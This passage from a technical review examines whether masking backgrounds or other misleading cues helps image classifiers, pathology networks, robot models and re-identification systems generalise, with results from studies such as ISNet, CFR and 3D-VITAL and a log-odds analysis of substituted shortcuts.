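| ConvNeXt | Late | 88.8% | 78.4% |
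| ConvNeXt | Early | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| ViT | None | 89.4% | 68.4% |
| ViT | Late | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| ViT | Early | 91.4% | 88.8% |

Early masking raised accuracy on substituted backgrounds by 11 points for ConvNeXt and 20 for the transformer, and accuracy on usual backgrounds also rose slightly. Late masking helped much less, probably because background information had already spread by then. Applying the mask one stage earlier in a small ConvNeXt raised its accuracy on substituted backgrounds from 77.2% to 81.2%, while masking the image itself gave 88.0%.

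In the transformer, a "class token" gathers information from the whole image, including the background. Leaving this token out and classifying from the visible patches alone raised late masking's score from 74.8% to 84.5%.

Results also depended on how many of the weights were trained. In another set of runs, the researchers kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only the final classifier. Without masking, training all the weights instead lowered this transformer's accuracy on substituted backgrounds from about 77% to 68.4%. Accuracy on usual backgrounds barely changed, so the drop would not have appeared in a test on those backgrounds alone. With early masking, training all the weights raised accuracy on substituted backgrounds from 86.9% to 88.8%. ConvNeXt, by contrast, improved with full training even without masking.

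Masking only the training images helped less than masking the test images too. With fixed pretrained weights, ConvNeXt scored 66.0% on substituted backgrounds without masking, 67.2% with masked training images, and 80.1% with masked training and test images. The transformer was less sensitive, scoring 76.7%, 82.2% and 86.9% in the same three conditions. The researchers trained a segmentation model on hand-labelled bird outlines to produce the masks, and it remained fairly accurate on the substituted backgrounds. Without such labels, the masks might be poorer and the gain smaller.

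### Training a network to ignore the background

Masking only the training images can even be disastrous. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, trained a network on chest X-rays in which they had masked everything but the lungs. Its average F1 score on X-rays from other hospitals was 0.645 with masks at test and 0.217 without them. (F1 combines the share of a class's images that the network finds with the share of its answers for that class that are correct.)

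An alternative, ISNet, receives the full image in both training and use. During training, layer-wise relevance propagation estimates how much each pixel contributed to the network's score for a class. A mask marks the object, and the loss penalizes contributions from outside it. Suppose the pixels of a pug contribute 1.2 to the score for "pug" and a triangle in the corner contributes 2.8. The loss penalizes the 2.8, which pushes the network to rely on the dog's pixels instead. It also penalizes negative contributions from the background, because ruling out a class by its background is a shortcut too. Once trained, the network needs no mask and runs as fast as an ordinary network of the same design.

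Bassi and colleagues tested this on photographs of three dog breeds. In the background of every training image, they added a triangle for pugs, a circle for Tibetan mastiffs or a square for Pekingese. The test images had the same shapes, no shapes, or shapes that matched the wrong breed. The table gives the average F1 score for the three breeds.

| Training method | Matched test | Shapes removed | Conflict test |
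|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 |
| Segment, then classify | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.518 |
| ISNet | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |
| Ordinary, trained without shapes | – | 0.556 | – |

Out of 201 test images, the ordinary network classified 192 correctly with the original shapes, 89 without shapes and 10 with misleading shapes. ISNet's scores hardly changed across these conditions. The ordinary network scored 0.926 with the original shapes, well above ISNet, largely by recognising the triangles, circles and squares. The same kind of network scored 0.556 when trained on photographs without shapes, so ISNet learned about as much from the dogs as an ordinary network could from this small dataset.

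The network with a penalty on input gradients, which measure how small pixel changes affect the output, matched ISNet when the shapes were removed. But its predictions still followed the shapes when they were present and misleading. A conflict test is useful because it reveals this reliance, which the test without shapes missed.

ISNet also did better on X-rays without planted shapes. The training images for COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs came from different sources, so anything typical of a source could predict the diagnosis. On X-rays from other hospitals, the average F1 score was 0.546 for an ordinary network, 0.645 for the network that received masked images and 0.773 for ISNet. Because no misleading cue was planted, the experiment cannot show exactly which cue ISNet stopped using. ISNet's penalty applies only outside the lungs, so it does not protect against misleading cues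 inside them.

### Cell nuclei and differences between hospitals

On microscope slides, misleading cues can be part of the object itself. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which changes the colour and texture of cell nuclei much more than their shape and arrangement. Pathologists recognise cancer partly by the shape and arrangement of the nuclei.

Tomar, Binder and Kleppe (2024), in *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?*, used this difference to train a ResNet-50 on data from a single hospital. For each piece of tissue, they made a black-and-white mask that showed only the nuclei, without any colour or internal texture. The network processed both the tissue image and the mask, and training minimised

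λ‖*z* − *z*′‖² + BCE(*y*, *ŷ*) + BCE(*y*, *ŷ*′)

Here *y* is the correct answer (tumour or no tumour), and *ŷ* and *ŷ*′ are the predictions for the image and the mask. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is large when a prediction gives the correct answer a low probability. The first term measures the distance between the internal features *z* of the image and *z*′ of the mask, and λ sets its weight. The network can reduce this distance by extracting information from the image that is also visible in the mask. Half the time, the researchers also blacked out everything but the nuclei in the tissue image, which made the two inputs easier to align. During testing, the network received only the original image.

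The slides came from five Dutch medical centres. The researchers trained on one centre at a time and tested on the other four, with ten training runs per centre. Average accuracy rose from 62.4% with ordinary training to 89.2% with their method.

Much of this gain was also possible without masks. Random changes to the colours and sharpness of the training images raised ordinary training to 85.5%, and adding masks to these changes gave 91.8%. L2D, which generates varied versions of the training images, reached 89.1% with the same changes.

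Aligning the features was essential. Training on images and masks together, with colour changes but no alignment term, gave 87.8% accuracy. Removing the blacked-out tissue images as well lowered accuracy to 84.5%, slightly below ordinary training with colour changes. A network can apparently learn to classify the masks and still use hospital-specific colours in the images.

The masks also improved accuracy on other kinds of tissue, but by less. With colour changes used throughout, they raised accuracy from 71.7% to 78.8% on primary breast tumours and from 65.6% to 70.6% on tumours from six other organs. Of those organs, L2D did better on the kidney and endometrium. A small transformer also improved on the Dutch slides, but its results on other tissue were mixed. Tomar and colleagues studied only tumour detection, so their results don't establish that nuclear shape is enough to grade tumours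 or predict survival.

### Directing a robot's attention

Which objects are relevant to a robot depends on its instruction. A mug matters when the robot is told to pick it up, but is clutter when the robot is told to fold a shirt. Robotic foundation models, which are large networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements, usually need further training on demonstrations of a particular task. The demonstrations show the correct movements but don't mark which parts of the image those movements depend on.

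In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to produce masks from an image and an instruction. The masks mark the robot, the relevant objects and other regions important for the movement. The robot model trains on unaltered images, with the masks as a target for its attention, the weights that determine how much it uses each image patch. At test, it runs without masks.

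Suppose an image has four patches and the mask marks the first two. The target is then 50% of the attention on each of these and none on the others. If the model divides its attention 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the additional loss is

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.50

This loss can conflict with learning the movements. When the two gradients oppose each other, Sun and colleagues remove the conflicting part of the attention gradient. They did this in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, and training became unstable without it.

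Four models were tested on eight simulated tasks, first in familiar scenes and then with three to five unrelated objects on the table. With masking, the average success of the model π0.5 rose from 41% to 71% with the added objects and from 83% to 88% in familiar scenes. Every model improved on every task with the added objects. On a real robot arm, π0.5 performed five tasks, with 30 attempts per condition. Its average success rose from 27% to 53% with distractions and from 60% to 69% without them. The gain was small for folding cloth with socks on the table, where successes rose from 14 to 17.

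After this training, the model's attention overlapped almost completely with human-labelled masks. The loss directly rewards this overlap, so it is weak evidence of why the model succeeded. The added objects were also absent from training. The ordinary model's failures around them therefore don't prove that it had relied on a particular shortcut, because unfamiliar clutter could disrupt it for other reasons.

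In one real-world task, the robot had to put clothing in a cabinet whose right-hand door had always been closed during training. When Sun and colleagues opened that door for the test, the ordinary model succeeded in 23% of attempts and the model trained with masks in 53%.

### Vehicles and people in place recognition

A place-recognition system finds where a photograph was taken by comparing it with a stored collection. Buildings usually remain for years, while cars and people move, so masking movable objects seems sensible. *StructVPR++* (2025) shows cases in which two older methods returned photographs of the wrong place, which shared the new photograph's colour tone and had a similar vehicle ahead. In examples from *EfficientVPR* (2026), other methods wrongly matched places that had similar trees, cars and chimneys but different main buildings.

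These are selected examples, so they show that such errors occur but not how common they are. They also include no comparison between a network trained on masked vehicles and the same network trained on full images. The evidence that masking would help is therefore weaker for vehicles than for birds or X-rays.

*OpenFLAME* (2025) describes a positioning service for augmented reality that applies masks while it runs. The service detects objects such as chairs, backpacks and people, then ignores any visual features inside their boundaries. *StructVPR++* combines segmentation with ordinary images in training, but it also shows that segmentation does badly when the segments are wrong, when a scene contains too few distinct regions, or when a nearby object blocks the view.

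Whether a car is a useful landmark depends on the time between images. A parked car can help align two video frames taken a second apart, but it may be gone a month later. *Consensus Capture in Reference-Based UAV Video Stabilization* (2026) measures the effect of masking such objects in drone videos. In scenes where nothing moved, masking removed correct matches between frames but lowered mean average accuracy by at most 0.0024. The masks covered only 3 to 4% of the frame, so plenty of ground remained visible. Masking could remove much more from a street-level photograph full of parked cars.

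*Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025) surveys systems that build a map while tracking their own position in it. Some mask moving objects and fill the masked areas with a reconstructed background. More recent systems instead keep the moving objects and estimate their motion together with the camera's.

### Conditions for a gain

Masking helps little if the hidden region doesn't predict the label in training. Bassi and colleagues found no relevant bias in the backgrounds of the original dog photographs or of a set of face photographs. When they planted shapes in the images, ISNet matched but did not clearly exceed the accuracy of an ordinary network trained without shapes. On faces, ISNet scored 0.807 and the ordinary network 0.802. Ignoring the natural backgrounds apparently brought no extra benefit.

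Masking also improves recognition only if the cue becomes less reliable in use, which an ordinary benchmark may not reveal. Bassi and colleagues trained networks to detect tuberculosis on X-rays, with healthy and infected patients drawn from different sources. On new images from these sources, the ordinary network scored above 0.985 and ISNet 0.974, so a developer would have had no reason to choose ISNet. On X-rays from other sources, the ordinary network scored 0.566 and ISNet 0.738. Removing everything outside the lungs before classification gave only 0.576, perhaps because the lungs still contained misleading cues.

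Masking also helps only if researchers can separate the misleading cue from the diagnostic one. This is easy for a triangle beside a dog, because the two occupy different pixels. The stain on a nucleus covers the same pixels as the nucleus, so hiding only the surrounding tissue would have left the stain visible. Tomar and colleagues therefore had to discard the nucleus's colour and texture and keep only its shape.

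Finally, the visible part must contain enough diagnostic evidence, and the network must be able to use it. Tomar and colleagues checked this by editing the test images. Their network remained accurate when they filled the nuclei with a uniform dark colour and when they whitened everything else. When they painted the nuclei out, accuracy fell to chance and the network classified almost nothing as tumour. For this task, the shape and arrangement of nuclei were sufficient and necessary for the trained network.

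An error on a new background doesn't prove that the model lacks evidence for the object. Bersch and colleagues examined the patches inside a vision transformer and found errors in which many patches indicated the right object but the final prediction did not. They raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points by using these patches to re-rank the predictions, but measured this on the same images they had used to develop the method. In most of the additional errors on unrelated backgrounds, however, every patch had little evidence for the object, so better use of existing features would not fix them.

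### When context is worth keeping

If context stays reliable, masking it removes useful information. *Noise or Signal* estimates that an ordinarily trained network needs the background to classify about 35% of photographs. The network classified the originals correctly but failed when the object appeared on a random background.

The 35% figure is probably too high an estimate of how many objects are unrecognisable without context, because the composites also contain misleading backgrounds and pasting artefacts. The network trained on black backgrounds recognised 84.2% of objects without any context. *Noise or Signal* suggests that models may need the background when an object is blurry or distorted, as people sometimes do.

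Masking can also lower accuracy for reasons other than lost information. When the bird researchers trained only ConvNeXt's final classifier, masking lowered accuracy on usual backgrounds from 88.0% to 85.7%. This drop disappeared when they trained all the weights, so it probably came from the unfamiliar black areas rather than the loss of information about habitat.

Backgrounds can help even when they don't identify the exact class. A reef, for example, makes a fish more likely than a lorry, though it may not reveal which fish. When Bersch and colleagues tested networks on backgrounds alone, about a quarter of the wrong answers fell among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one, roughly nine times the rate expected by chance.

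The effect of an unrelated background also varied between scenes. With natural scenes, accuracy usually fell further as the object became less related to the background. For a smaller group of backgrounds, mostly human environments, accuracy rose instead. Masking every background would therefore remove interference in some images and useful context in others.

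## Does masking help to recognise individuals from new viewpoints?

A reef in the background can help a network recognise that an image shows a fish, but it is poor evidence of which individual fish the image shows. Re-identification is the task of taking a new image, called the query, and finding other images of the same animal, person or vehicle in a collection, called the gallery. A network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and ranks the gallery images by how similar their embeddings are to the query's.

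Re-identification is a hard test because individuals differ little, while photographs of the same individual can differ a lot. Two jaguars may differ mainly in the arrangement of their spots, and a scratch may be the main difference between two white cars of the same model. Photographs of one jaguar can differ in background, camera, light and pose. Background can also be a very effective shortcut, because the same trees appear behind an animal each time if it stays in one territory or a photographer takes ten pictures of it in a minute.

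Masking the background could therefore raise a re-identification score without improving the network's ability to recognise individuals from new viewpoints. Measuring that ability requires a test on viewpoints held out of training.

Studies in this field report two main scores. Retrieval@1 is the share of queries for which the top-ranked gallery image shows the right individual. Mean average precision (mAP) depends on the ranks of all the correct images. For each correct image, we calculate the share of images up to and including its rank that are correct. The average of these shares is the query's average precision, and mAP is the mean over all queries. For example, if a query's two correct images rank first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

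### Searching with and without the animal

The cow photographs that MegaDescriptor could match almost perfectly without their background are part of a larger test by Upadhyay and colleagues, Counterfactual Foreground Retrieval (CFR). CFR runs the same search, with the same network, queries and gallery, on three versions of every image: the full image, the animal alone ("foreground-only") and the surroundings alone ("shortcut-only"). For species whose outline counts as a shortcut, the shortcut result is the higher of the scores for the surroundings and a plain silhouette.

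Let *R* be the Retrieval@1 for one version of the images and *R*ᵣₐₙ𝒹 the score of a random ranking. For a single query, a random ranking succeeds with a probability equal to the share of gallery images that show the right individual. The signal in each version is its score above chance:

*S* = max(0, *R* − *R*ᵣₐₙ𝒹)

Two scores summarise the results:

CFR = min(*S*_full, *S*_foreground) / (1 − *R*ᵣₐₙ𝒹)

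SSI = min(1, *S*_shortcut / *S*_full)

The CFR score is high only if the network does well on both the full images and the animal alone. The shortcut signal indicator (SSI) compares the signal in the surroundings or silhouette with the signal in the full image.

The table shows the results of applying the formulas to DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model that had no extra training on these animals. Each Saimaa seal has a unique pattern of rings in its fur, and the StripeSpotter dataset contains images of zebras' striped flanks. The calculation assumes that the silhouettes alone did no better than the shortcut-only images.

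| | Saimaa seals | StripeSpotter zebras |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Full image | 46.6% | 82.1% |
| Foreground-only | 24.4% | 81.6% |
| Shortcut-only | 39.1% | 3.2% |
| CFR | 23.9% | 81.0% |
| SSI | 83.7% | 0.3% |

For the seals, DINOv3 scored 45.9 points above chance with the full image, 23.7 with only the animal and 38.4 with only the surroundings. The CFR is 23.7 / 99.3 = 23.9%, and the SSI is 38.4 / 45.9 = 83.7%. DINOv3 found the right seal more often from the surroundings than from the seal itself. Some of the images came from automatic cameras, which could photograph a returning seal against the same background, but the test does not identify the source of the signal. The score for the animal may also be low partly because the masked images were unlike those the network was trained on.

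The zebra result is close to ideal, since removing the surroundings lowered the score by half a point and the surroundings alone were almost useless for recognising individuals. However, these images were already cropped to the flank, so they had little background to remove.

Networks that score the same on full images can differ greatly when parts of the images are masked. On photographs of humpback whales' flukes, MegaDescriptor and MiewID, another network for animal re-identification, both scored about 88%. From the surroundings alone, MiewID scored 72.1% and MegaDescriptor 28.4%. On a dolphin dataset, MegaDescriptor was 39 points ahead on full images (85.2% against 45.8%), but only 6 points ahead when the dolphin alone was visible (35.6% against 29.9%). Someone comparing the networks only on full images would have greatly overestimated the difference in how well they recognised dolphins.

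Errors at the edges of the masks are unlikely to explain these patterns. Upadhyay and colleagues shrank and enlarged the masks by up to about 20% of the animal's area, and both summary scores changed little. The scores changed more when they cut holes in the image of the animal, as expected if the scores depend on the animal's appearance.

### Training on animals without backgrounds

Upadhyay and colleagues then tested whether masking during training reduces the reliance on surroundings. They trained four versions of MegaDescriptor on the same 22 datasets. They used only full images for one version, and masked the background 25%, 50% and 75% of the time for the other three, respectively. They tested all four on these datasets and on 12 others not used in training.

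A dataset counted as shortcut-driven if the network had a CFR below 50% and an SSI above 50% on it. Seven of the 34 datasets were shortcut-driven without masking. There were still seven with 25% masking, but only four with 50% and three with 75%. No dataset moved into this group at any level of masking.

These counts overstate the improvement. Some datasets left the group because their SSI fell while their CFR stayed low. On those datasets, the surroundings had become less useful to the network, but it still did not recognise the animals well.

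Two other datasets, one of giant pandas and one of spotted hyenas, already had a high CFR before masking, and masking lowered their SSI below 50%. Before masking, the hyenas' CFR was about 52% and their SSI about 61%, calculated from the published scores. The network had not trained on the hyena dataset, so this result shows that reduced reliance on surroundings can carry over to new data.

On AerialCattle2017, a dataset of drone footage of cows, CFR and SSI both stayed high at every level of masking. The network could recognise individual cows, but it could also identify them from the shortcut-only images, where the cow had been removed. When only some images are masked, the backgrounds in the rest remain as predictive as before. The shortcut-only images also contain a hole in the shape of the cow, which may help the network identify it.

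The experiment did not hold out any viewpoints. A seal dataset can include several poses, but the results do not separate familiar poses from new ones, so the drop from seven datasets to three is evidence only about surroundings.

### The two sides of a jaguar

Rueda-Toicen and colleagues measured background and viewpoint separately. They collected photographs of 31 jaguars from the Pantanal, a wetland in Brazil, and used 1,895 for training and 371 for testing. Before splitting the photographs, they removed near-duplicates, which would have let a network match two almost identical frames without recognising the animal.

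To measure reliance on the background, they cut out the jaguar, filled the gap with generated vegetation and divided the resulting mAP by the mAP for the jaguar alone:

BG/FG = mAP / mAP(jaguar only)

A ratio above 1 means the network matches individuals better by their background than by their appearance. The table shows three networks without further training, and one of them after training on cut-out jaguars.

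| Network | Jaguar only | Background only | BG/FG |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 0.238 | 0.278 | 1.17 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.199 | 0.206 | 1.03 |
| MiewID-MSv2 | 0.292 | 0.151 | 0.52 |
| MiewID-MSv2, trained on cut-outs | 0.472 | 0.148 | 0.31 |

MiewID-MSv2 has the same architecture as EfficientNetV2-M but was pretrained on images of 49 wild species. Its much lower ratio suggests that training data matter more here than architecture.

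Training on cut-outs lowered the ratio from 0.52 to 0.31, almost entirely because the network recognised the jaguar better. The background score hardly changed, so a lower ratio does not necessarily mean that the network extracts less information from the background. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of masking, because no network received the same training on full photographs. That training might also have improved recognition of the coat.

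Jaguars are especially difficult to recognise from new viewpoints because the rosettes on their left and right sides form different patterns. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues compared searches for images of the same side with searches for images of the opposite side, using 123 images of left flanks and 98 of right flanks. They masked the background in both training and testing.

They also examined random mirroring of the training images, a common form of augmentation. A mirrored left flank may look like a right flank, but its pattern differs from that of the jaguar's real right flank.

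| Training on cut-outs | mAP, same side | mAP, opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| Without mirrored images | 0.716 | 0.477 |
| With mirrored images | 0.632 | 0.490 |

Masking the background left a large viewpoint problem. With no background in any image, mAP still fell by 0.24 when the query and the gallery showed opposite sides. Mirroring hardly improved matching across sides and made matching on the same side worse.

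A network could match some opposite sides of a jaguar by the face, build or other features visible from both. It may also have memorised which two sides belong together. The researchers divided the images so that each individual was represented in the test, which suggests that the same jaguars appeared in training. If the network saw both sides of a jaguar under one name, it could learn that the two patterns belong to the same animal. That would not help it recognise the other side of a new jaguar photographed from only one side.

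The training objective also affected matching across sides. With a newer version of MiewID, mAP for opposite sides ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 depending on the objective. All the networks were trained on cut-outs, so the difference cannot have come from whether the background was visible.

Reliance on background also poorly predicted how networks treated the two sides. The researchers measured how similar each network's embedding of a jaguar was to its embedding of the mirror image. A value near 1 means the network barely distinguishes a pattern from its reflection. Across 15 networks, the rank correlation between mirror similarity and BG/FG was only 0.31, and with so few networks the true value could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. EVA-02 had a fairly low BG/FG of 0.66 but a mirror similarity of 0.997.

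### A different object on the same background

Placing similar objects on identical backgrounds also makes the background uninformative, without masking it. *NearID* (Cvejic, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) used this method to teach a network to tell objects apart. Its dataset contains two or three images of each of 19,386 objects, on different backgrounds and sometimes from different sides. Generative models replaced the object in an image with a similar one and left the background unchanged, which produced more than 316,000 "distractors".

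In the conflict test for identity, the network must judge two images of one object on different backgrounds to be more similar than images of two different objects on the same background. The network succeeds on an object only if it gets all of that object's comparisons right, up to six per object. SigLIP2, a widely used image encoder, succeeded on 30.7% of the objects. Cvejic and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained a small added module on the distractors, which raised the figure to 99.2%.

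During this training, the researchers blacked out the background in 50% of the reference images, 20% of the other images of the same object and 60% of the distractors. They masked the distractors to keep the network from recognising them by flaws at the edge of the inserted object. They then repeated the training without masking. On full images, both versions succeeded on about 99% of objects, so masking was not responsible for the improvement.

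Distractors, which share the reference image's background but not its identity, mattered far more than masking. They contradict the background cue, whereas masking only removes it. With a standard training loss that ignored distractors, Cvejic and colleagues achieved a success rate of 61.0%. Adding distractors to the same loss raised the rate to 99.6%.

The masked and unmasked versions did differ when the researchers removed the backgrounds from the test images. One such test used objects with a single altered part, and a good network should give a lower similarity when the altered part is larger. The correlation between the network's similarities and the correct ordering was 0.641 with masking in training and 0.391 without it. In a stricter test on altered parts, the success rate was 32% with masking and 21% without it. Part of this advantage may come from training on black backgrounds,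 which only the masked version had done.

Masking at test time can still help a network that has not learned to ignore the background. Removing the backgrounds raised the success rates of SigLIP2 and two other standard encoders by 34 to 43 points on the original distractors. The network trained on distractors lost about 4 points, perhaps because the mask removed some information at the edge of the object.

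*NearID* does not measure recognition at viewpoints held out of training, although some of its pairs show an object from the front and the back. Pairs with different viewpoints also have different backgrounds, so the success rate reflects both changes. The improvement to 99.2% is strong evidence that a network can learn to ignore a shared background, but not that it can recognise an object from a side it was not trained on.

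### The front and rear of a vehicle

Vehicles are useful for studying viewpoint because they are rigid, unlike animals, and many are nearly identical. In *Generalization Limits in Vehicle Re-Identification*, Ben Mabrouk, Tadros and colleagues (2026) found that for at least 90% of the test vehicles in each of two standard datasets, VeRI-Wild and VeRi776, the training set contained several other vehicles of the same type, colour and model. A high score could therefore depend on knowledge of those particular models.

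The researchers trained three recent networks on saloons, people carriers, vans, SUVs and estate cars, then tested them on these types and on new ones, including hatchbacks, buses, lorries and pick-ups. In the same-view test, the query and the correct gallery images all showed the front of the vehicle. In the different-view test, the query showed the front and the correct images showed the rear. The table gives the range of mAP across the three networks.

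| Dataset and vehicle types | Same view | Different view |
|---|---|---|
| VeRI-Wild, familiar types | 99.1–99.8% | 96.9–97.9% |
| VeRI-Wild, new types | 79.6–84.2% | 50.2–56.6% |
| VeRi776, familiar types | 93.1–94.9% | 88.9–91.6% |
| VeRi776, new types | 66.5–69.4% | 44.5–46.6% |

On VeRI-Wild, changing the view lowered each network's score by 1 to 3 points for familiar vehicle types, but by 28 to 30 points for new ones. The training images showed both fronts and rears, so the viewpoints were not new. The networks had apparently learned how the front and rear of familiar types go together, and this knowledge did not transfer well to a bus or a pick-up. In the category recognition experiments, networks also had difficulty recognising a known car from a direction from which they had not seen it.

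Some of the failures are unavoidable. A sticker, scratch or distinctive logo on the front of a car is not visible from behind. Ben Mabrouk and colleagues give the example of a query that shows a vehicle from the front, while the rear images in the gallery differ in their cargo, which can't be seen from the front.

Suppose the gallery contains one rear photograph of each of four white pick-ups of the same model, and the query shows the front of one of them. If the two sides share only colour and model, the correct photograph is equally likely to be in any of the four places. Retrieval@1 would be 25% on average, and the expected average precision would be

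(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.52

No mask can raise this limit, because the query image does not contain the necessary evidence. More photographs would help if they showed both the front and rear of the same vehicle, for example as frames from a video of it driving past.

The scores of about 97% for familiar types may be possible because colour and model are enough to identify a vehicle when few others in the gallery look like it. The photographs may also share non-diagnostic cues, such as the light at a particular time of day, and one of the three networks, TransReID, uses camera and viewpoint information as an additional input. Ben Mabrouk and colleagues did not mask backgrounds or test these cues separately, so their results do not show how much of the score comes from the vehicle.

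### Training on one viewpoint and testing on another

Grolleau, Sabourin and colleagues (2026) tested new viewpoints more directly in *3D-VITAL*. They trained networks to recognise people in photographs taken only from a drone or only from the ground, then had the networks match photographs across the two views. They tried to supply the missing viewpoint instead of masking the background.

A reconstruction model turns each photograph into a three-dimensional figure with a textured surface. The researchers then render this figure from other directions and add the results to the training images. But a photograph of someone's front does not show their back, so the model has to generate it. The generated back may have a plausible jacket but lack the stain or logo on the real one. Every rendered image keeps the person's name as its label, so the remedy introduces a new non-diagnostic cue, a texture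 that predicts the label in training but does not belong to the person.

Because the researchers know the position of the original camera, they can calculate which parts of the figure were visible in the photograph. They use this visibility map in three ways:

- **Filtering.** They compare the visible parts of the rendered images with the original photograph and discard the reconstructions for the half of the photographs that match worst.
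- **Attention.** They train the network to direct its attention towards patches that were visible in the original.
- **Weighting.** They give rendered images with little visible surface less influence on one part of the training loss.

The attention target resembles the one used for robots, but with a different loss. If *v*ⱼ is the share of the target assigned to patch *j* and *α*ⱼ the network's attention to it, the additional loss is

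−Σⱼ *v*ⱼ ln *α*ⱼ

Suppose four patches of a rendered image are 100%, 50%, 50% and 0% visible. Dividing each percentage by their sum gives a target of 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The loss is 1.39 if the network spreads its attention evenly, and falls to its minimum of 1.04 when the attention matches the target.

The table shows results on AG-ReID, a dataset of 388 people, for networks trained only on drone photographs.

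| Training | Drone query, ground gallery | Ground query, drone gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | 42.6% | 31.9% |
| With rendered views | 45.6% | 46.1% |
| With rendered views and attention target | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| With rendered views and filtering | 50.7% | 52.0% |
| With rendered views and all three uses of the map | 52.1% | 53.2% |

These are mAP scores at a viewpoint absent from the real training images. For ground queries, adding the rendered views raised the score by 14 points, and the attention target alone added about 4 more. Filtering out poor reconstructions added about 6 points when used alone. The attention target also helped networks trained only on ground photographs, by 2.5 points in one direction and 3.3 in the other.

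The visibility map also changed how wide a range of rendered views was useful. Without the map, extending the range from 30 to 60 degrees on either side lowered mAP, probably because the wider views contained more invented surface. For drone queries, mAP fell from 46.9% to 45.6% without the map but rose from 49.8% to 52.1% with it.

A test on computer-generated cattle gave a larger gain. The networks were trained only on side views, then had to match a view from above to a gallery of side views. An ordinary vision transformer reached an mAP of 19.8%, and *3D-LENS*, the earlier method on which the new one builds, reached 32.1%. The full new method reached 47.8%. Single-image reconstruction may work less well on real animals in undergrowth.

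The attention result is the closest evidence here that keeping a network from relying on a misleading region can improve recognition from a new viewpoint. But the misleading region was invented texture, not a natural background, and Grolleau and colleagues left it in the image because it still shows the person's outline and pose. The network also had rendered examples of other viewpoints. The gain therefore doesn't show that masking alone would work when all the training images come from one side.

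### Masking heads, clothing and tags

Researchers can also restrict a network to one part of the body. *Individual identification of brown bears using pose-aware metric learning* (Rosenberg, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes PoseSwin, a network that uses photographs of the head and information about the head's pose. Cropping to the head removes most of the landscape and the body. The pose information addresses a different problem, which is that a bear's face looks different from the front and from the side.

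A head crop does not remove every shortcut. When Upadhyay and colleagues tested DINOv3 on crops of the bears' heads, it identified the right bear in 99.0% of full crops and 98.7% of crops with the surroundings masked. With the head masked instead, it still identified the right bear in 72.4% of crops. It could have used fur or scenery around the head, or the outline of the masked area. These results come from a general-purpose network, so they don't show how much PoseSwin uses the same cues.

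An individual's clothing, hair and tags stay the same only for a time, so whether to mask them depends on how long the match has to remain valid. A red jacket is useful for following someone through a station in one afternoon, but not for recognising them a month later.

None of these studies trained one network with a person's hair or clothing, an animal's tag or a region of a face masked, and another without masking, and then compared them at held-out viewpoints. Upadhyay and colleagues covered parts of animals in test images, which changed the scores more than covering parts of the background did. Grolleau and colleagues erased random areas of their training images, but did not compare this with training without erasure. Neither experiment shows what would happen if a network had to learn without a particular conspicuous feature.

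This kind of masking could help, as hiding the outline did in the earlier teapot example. If a network recognises people from the front by the logos on their jackets, masking the logos could make it use their build or the colour of their trousers, which are also visible from behind. If it used the jacket buttons instead, it would still fail to recognise people from behind.

To test this, researchers could train one network on full images and another on images with the logos masked, then test both networks at familiar and new viewpoints. Suppose masking raised Retrieval@1 from 60% to 70% at familiar viewpoints and from 30% to 40% at new ones. Recognition would have improved, but the gap between viewpoints would still be 30 points. If the score at new viewpoints rose from 30% to 55% instead, the gap would shrink to 15 points, which would be evidence that masking had helped with the change of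 viewpoint itself. The backgrounds would need to be equally unfamiliar in both tests, or the gap could also reflect a change of scene.

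## When does a network turn to another shortcut instead?

A network that can no longer use the logo on a jacket may use the buttons instead. After one cue is masked, the network can still learn any other cue that predicts the labels, and it tends to learn the most available one. If that cue is also non-diagnostic, the network may replace one shortcut with another. In experiments with coloured shapes, Scimeca and colleagues found that networks relied mainly on size once colour no longer predicted the label.

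### How masking one cue exposes another

The earlier log-odds example extends to three cues. The object's shape is right 90% of the time, as before. The background and a second object beside the first are non-diagnostic, and each is right 95% of the time. If the cues err independently within each class, the shape adds 2.20 to the log-odds of the class it indicates, and the other two add 2.94 each. The table gives an ideal learner's total log-odds for the correct class when the shape is right. The learner answers correctly when the total is positive.

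| Misleading cues | Nothing masked | Background masked | Both masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Background | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Second object | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Both | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

With nothing masked, a misleading second object causes no errors as long as the background indicates the correct answer, because the two cues cancel out and the shape determines the answer. Masking the background removes the cue that offset the second object, so the learner makes errors it did not make before. But its reliance on the second object has not increased, since that cue contributes 2.94 in both cases.

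Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calls this the loss of accidental support and proves exactly when it happens in a linear model. Let *M* be the total for a group of images and *s* the contribution of a cue that favours the correct class in those images. Neutralising the cue makes the model fail on the group exactly when 0 < *M* ≤ *s*. Here *M* is 2.20 and *s* is 2.94, so the model fails.

The lowest total rises from −3.69 in the first column to −0.75 in the second and 2.20 in the third. Alavi proves that, in this model, neutralising more cues never lowers accuracy on the worst group, even when it lowers accuracy on other groups. Neutralising every cue isn't always necessary. If the shape were right 97% of the time, it would contribute 3.48, and masking either of the other cues would be enough.

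Masking the background can also make a deep network rely more on the second object. While the network can use the background to keep errors rare, it learns other cues slowly, an effect called gradient starvation. Masking the background strengthens the gradient for learning the second object. However, an increase in errors when the second object is misleading does not by itself show greater reliance, because masking can also cause that increase without changing how much the network relies on the object.

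### Two shortcuts in pictures of cars

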